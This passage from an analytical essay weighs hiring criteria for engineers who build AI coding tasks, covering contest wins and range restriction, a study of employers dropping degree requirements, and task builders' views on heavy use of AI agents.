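Contest results are harder to judge because Sackett and colleagues did not evaluate them. The best-known evidence comes from Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, who said in a talk that among people the company had hired, having won programming contests was associated with worse performance later. Without the data behind his remark, it is hard to know how large the effect was or how many winners it involved.

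The more serious problem is that Norvig was talking about people who already had the job. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 have won contests. Forty of the winners would do excellent work, as would 180 of the other 900, so a winner is twice as likely to be excellent (40% against 20%). The company hires all 100 winners because of their medals. It interviews everyone else rigorously and hires 150 of them, 90 of whom are excellent. Among its employees, 40% of the winners are excellent, compared with 60% of the others, so contest wins appear to predict worse work even though they predicted better work among applicants.

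Studying only the people who were hired, a problem called range restriction, normally makes a useful criterion look weaker than it is. Here the selection makes contest wins look harmful. Norvig's remark is poor evidence that Google should avoid contest winners, but it could still mean that the company had been too easily impressed by them. If so, the remedy would be to interview winners as hard as everyone else.

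Contests also probably reward different abilities from engineering. Teams at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) have five hours to solve 12 problems. Bartek Klin, an Oxford computer scientist who coaches such teams, said the contest rewards speed under pressure, which may not carry over to practical engineering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI and DeepMind AI outperform top students in global coding contest*. He added that very hard problems outside contests can take six months of thought. His point is quite relevant to Polaris, which is supposed to measure long projects.

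TechSpot also names Brin and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as former contestants. Two famous examples are weak evidence that the contest predicts good work unless we also know how the other contestants turned out.

A contest background may help someone write better tests. Contestants submit programs to hidden tests and learn that a solution can handle ordinary cases but fail at a boundary, like the late-fee function at exactly 30 days. People who have set contest problems would have even more relevant experience, since they must write both the instruction and the hidden tests, but Google's stated preference is for people who have competed.

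Skill at contest programming is no longer scarce. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models had solved all 12 of that year's ICPC problems, while the best human team solved 10. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the hardest. Polaris needs people who can find what models still do badly, and they are unlikely to find it in short, well-defined puzzles.

### What happens when employers drop degrees

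Removing a degree requirement doesn't necessarily change who gets the job. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, tracked about 11,300 roles for which large firms had dropped the requirement since 2014. It used online career histories to compare hires before and after the change, counting each occupation at each employer as one role.

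In roles that dropped the requirement for a bachelor's degree, the share of new hires without one rose by 3.5 percentage points on average. Few roles had dropped it, so across the US economy this came to about 97,000 extra hires without a degree each year, out of 77 million total hires, or roughly one in 800.

Firms varied widely around that average. At 37% of them, the share of hires without degrees rose by nearly a fifth. Another 45% made no meaningful change, and the remaining 18% hired more people without degrees for a while, then went back to hiring fewer. Technology firms, including Amazon and Oracle, were overrepresented in the group that made no meaningful change, although Apple was among the firms that did change.

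Sigelman and colleagues think hiring managers often keep using a degree as a rough guide after the ad stops mentioning it, because they are under pressure to fill the job and a graduate seems less risky. They also suggest that many of the firms that made no change may have had few good candidates left to find, because they were already hiring somewhat more people without degrees. That could apply to Google too, since it already accepted equivalent experience. The figures are only a rough guide to a small, highly paid team in 2026, because they end in 2023 and rely on online career histories, which may miss some workers.

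At the firms that did change, 58% of the hires without degrees were still there after two years, compared with 48% of the graduates. The higher retention is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they did better work. People without degrees who moved into such roles got an average raise of about 25%, and they may have stayed because other employers still required a degree.

Outsiders could judge Google's policy by comparing the share of Polaris engineers without a degree to the share on similar DeepMind teams, but Google has published neither figure.

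### What task builders look for

The people Barber and Denain interviewed, who build or use training tasks, gave different criteria from Besiroglu's. They said that building the environment mostly takes engineering skill, but that a good task takes more. One founder ranked domain knowledge and expert prompting above skill in machine learning. A researcher added product sense, a feel for how people use these tools.

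Several also valued long experience with the most advanced models. One researcher thought a very heavy user of Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at judging what models can and can't yet do. That is plausible, because someone who gives an agent real work every day sees where it fails, and those failures are good material for tasks. Another researcher said the best people were probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used".

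These are a small group's opinions, and nobody has checked them against the quality of the tasks that different people produce. They cover office work as well as coding. Domain knowledge for an accounting task means accounting, but for Polaris it mostly means software engineering, which the listing already requires.

The listing fits this advice fairly well. Google requires familiarity with AI coding tools, which is much less demanding than heavy use, and prefers people who have designed benchmarks or rubrics. Barber and Denain don't report any interviewee mentioning contests or degrees. By their account, an engineer who has spent a year giving agents difficult work and keeping notes on the failures might be a better choice than an Olympiad medallist who has rarely used an agent.
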